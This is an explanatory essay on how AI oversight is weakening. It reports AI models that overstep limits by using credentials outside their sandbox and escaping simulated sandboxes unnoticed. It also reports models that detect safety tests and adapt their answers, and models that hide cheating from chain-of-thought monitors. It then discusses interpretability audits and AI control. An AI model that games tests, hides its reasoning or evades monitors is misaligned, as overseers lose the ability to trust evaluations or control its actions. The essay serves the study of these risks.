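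The comparison with the 2017 Facebook bot has limits. In the published experiment, the bot had a fixed partner that helped keep its messages close to English. A chain of thought lacks this check because only the model itself has to be able to use it. But today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, and most of their reasoning remains readable. OpenAI reported that when its agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning was transparent.

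The problem is also harder to fix now. Lewis and his co-authors got their bots to use English again by training them further on human conversations. Baker and colleagues tried a similar-sounding fix, penalising a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat, but the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. Developers who reward reasoning for looking good may therefore hide misconduct, whereas gibberish at least makes it obvious that something has gone wrong. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reported that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to the misconduct.

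Google DeepMind said that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a significant decline in how well GPT-6 Astra could be monitored, according to 凤凰网科技. This may be because the models need to write out less of their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read, rather than because they are writing in coded language.

### Models that recognise tests

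People can test a model's behaviour without understanding how it works. But the results are informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and models increasingly produce reasoning about whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports what the institute found before several models were released. In one set of tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend, in 96 per cent of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor.

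The 96 per cent figure does not by itself show that Mythos 5.2 can distinguish a test from real work, because the model might raise the possibility of a test just as often in ordinary conversations. But OpenAI also says that its newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

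A model's suspicion that it is being tested could greatly distort the results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of evaluation cases, evaluators will measure a rate of about 1.4 per cent (0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10). If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real work, the rate there will be 9.1 per cent (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10). The important figure is how much suspicion changes the misbehaviour rate, because the results are not distorted if the model behaves the same either way.

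Anthropic has published a good deal about how often its models recognise tests, but much less about how this affects their behaviour. When it audits a model, an investigator uses interpretability tools to look for signs of particular internal states, and another model scores the evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the results for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating in which direction, or how far, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic had studied the question before. In 2025 its researchers suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found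 that misbehaviour increased in some tests.

A model that believes it is being tested does not always behave better. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 justified attacking real people on the ground that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against treating a model's belief that nothing was at stake as an excuse for bad behaviour in a test. The incident supports them, since it shows that such a belief can be wrong.

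Anthropic's own results for Mythos 5.2 look encouraging. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach, it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, another recent model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the improvement in November. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39 per cent may therefore reflect better recognition of tests. It is unlikely that all of it does, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well with less sign of test awareness.

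Three weeks later, AISI reported the results of a test in which models were told to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, and a Chinese headline announcing a marked rise in successful escapes were both accurate, although they described the same model. Anthropic measured how often the model crossed a boundary without being asked to, while AISI measured how well it could do so when asked.

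The 45 per cent also excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. Including those, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 45). But someone who obtained an equally capable model that refused less often could not rely on refusals to prevent escapes. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

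### Whether safety requires understanding

Researchers disagree about what to do with a system they can test but not explain. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that it was unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how such powerful systems work. He hoped that by 2027 researchers could examine a model much as doctors scan a brain, and reliably detect most of its problems. He thought that a dangerous tendency should leave traces inside a model even if the model behaved well in every test.

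Some experimental evidence supports examining a model's internals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known biases of the systems that score AI answers, and to avoid admitting it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. However, the successful teams also learned a lot from searching the training data, which requires no understanding of the network, and one team's failure is weak evidence about the limits of conversation.

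Others would judge AI systems by their behaviour, without needing to understand their inner workings. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that large networks may be too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person could follow, and that years of effort had produced little of practical use. They preferred to study a model's overall patterns, as meteorologists study storms rather than single molecules. Anthropic's use of interpretability tools in its audits suggests that they underestimated how useful such tools could be, though the tools detect broad states, such as a model's awareness that it is being tested, and do not explain whole computations.

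Testing also has a statistical limit. If a model passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests that is 0.1 per cent, which would allow a million failures in a billion conversations. That would hardly matter for a chatbot that gives bad restaurant advice, but it would be far too many for an agent that could break into a hospital's computers. Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a model, unlike a drug in a clinical trial, may be able to notice that it is being tested.

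In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued that existing methods for looking inside a model miss too much to show that it is safe, even when they find nothing wrong. If researchers can explain what a model does on a quarter of the prompts they try, a dangerous computation could easily occur in the rest. He still thought interpretability worth pursuing as one safeguard among several, since its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests.

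Developers mostly work this way already. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on several sources, including experience with earlier models, knowledge of the training process, tests of behaviour and monitoring of the models Anthropic uses internally. It lists limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes and might be aware of tests more often than it believes. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in hacking tests and attributing the change to increased uncertainty.

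Other researchers want to depend as little as possible on knowing what a model is like. In their approach, called AI control, developers assume that the model may be working against them and set up restrictions and monitors that should prevent serious harm anyway. This doesn't require a full explanation of the network or honest behavior from the model in tests, but it depends on monitors that work, and AISI's results show monitors becoming less reliable as models improve. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to disguise or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.
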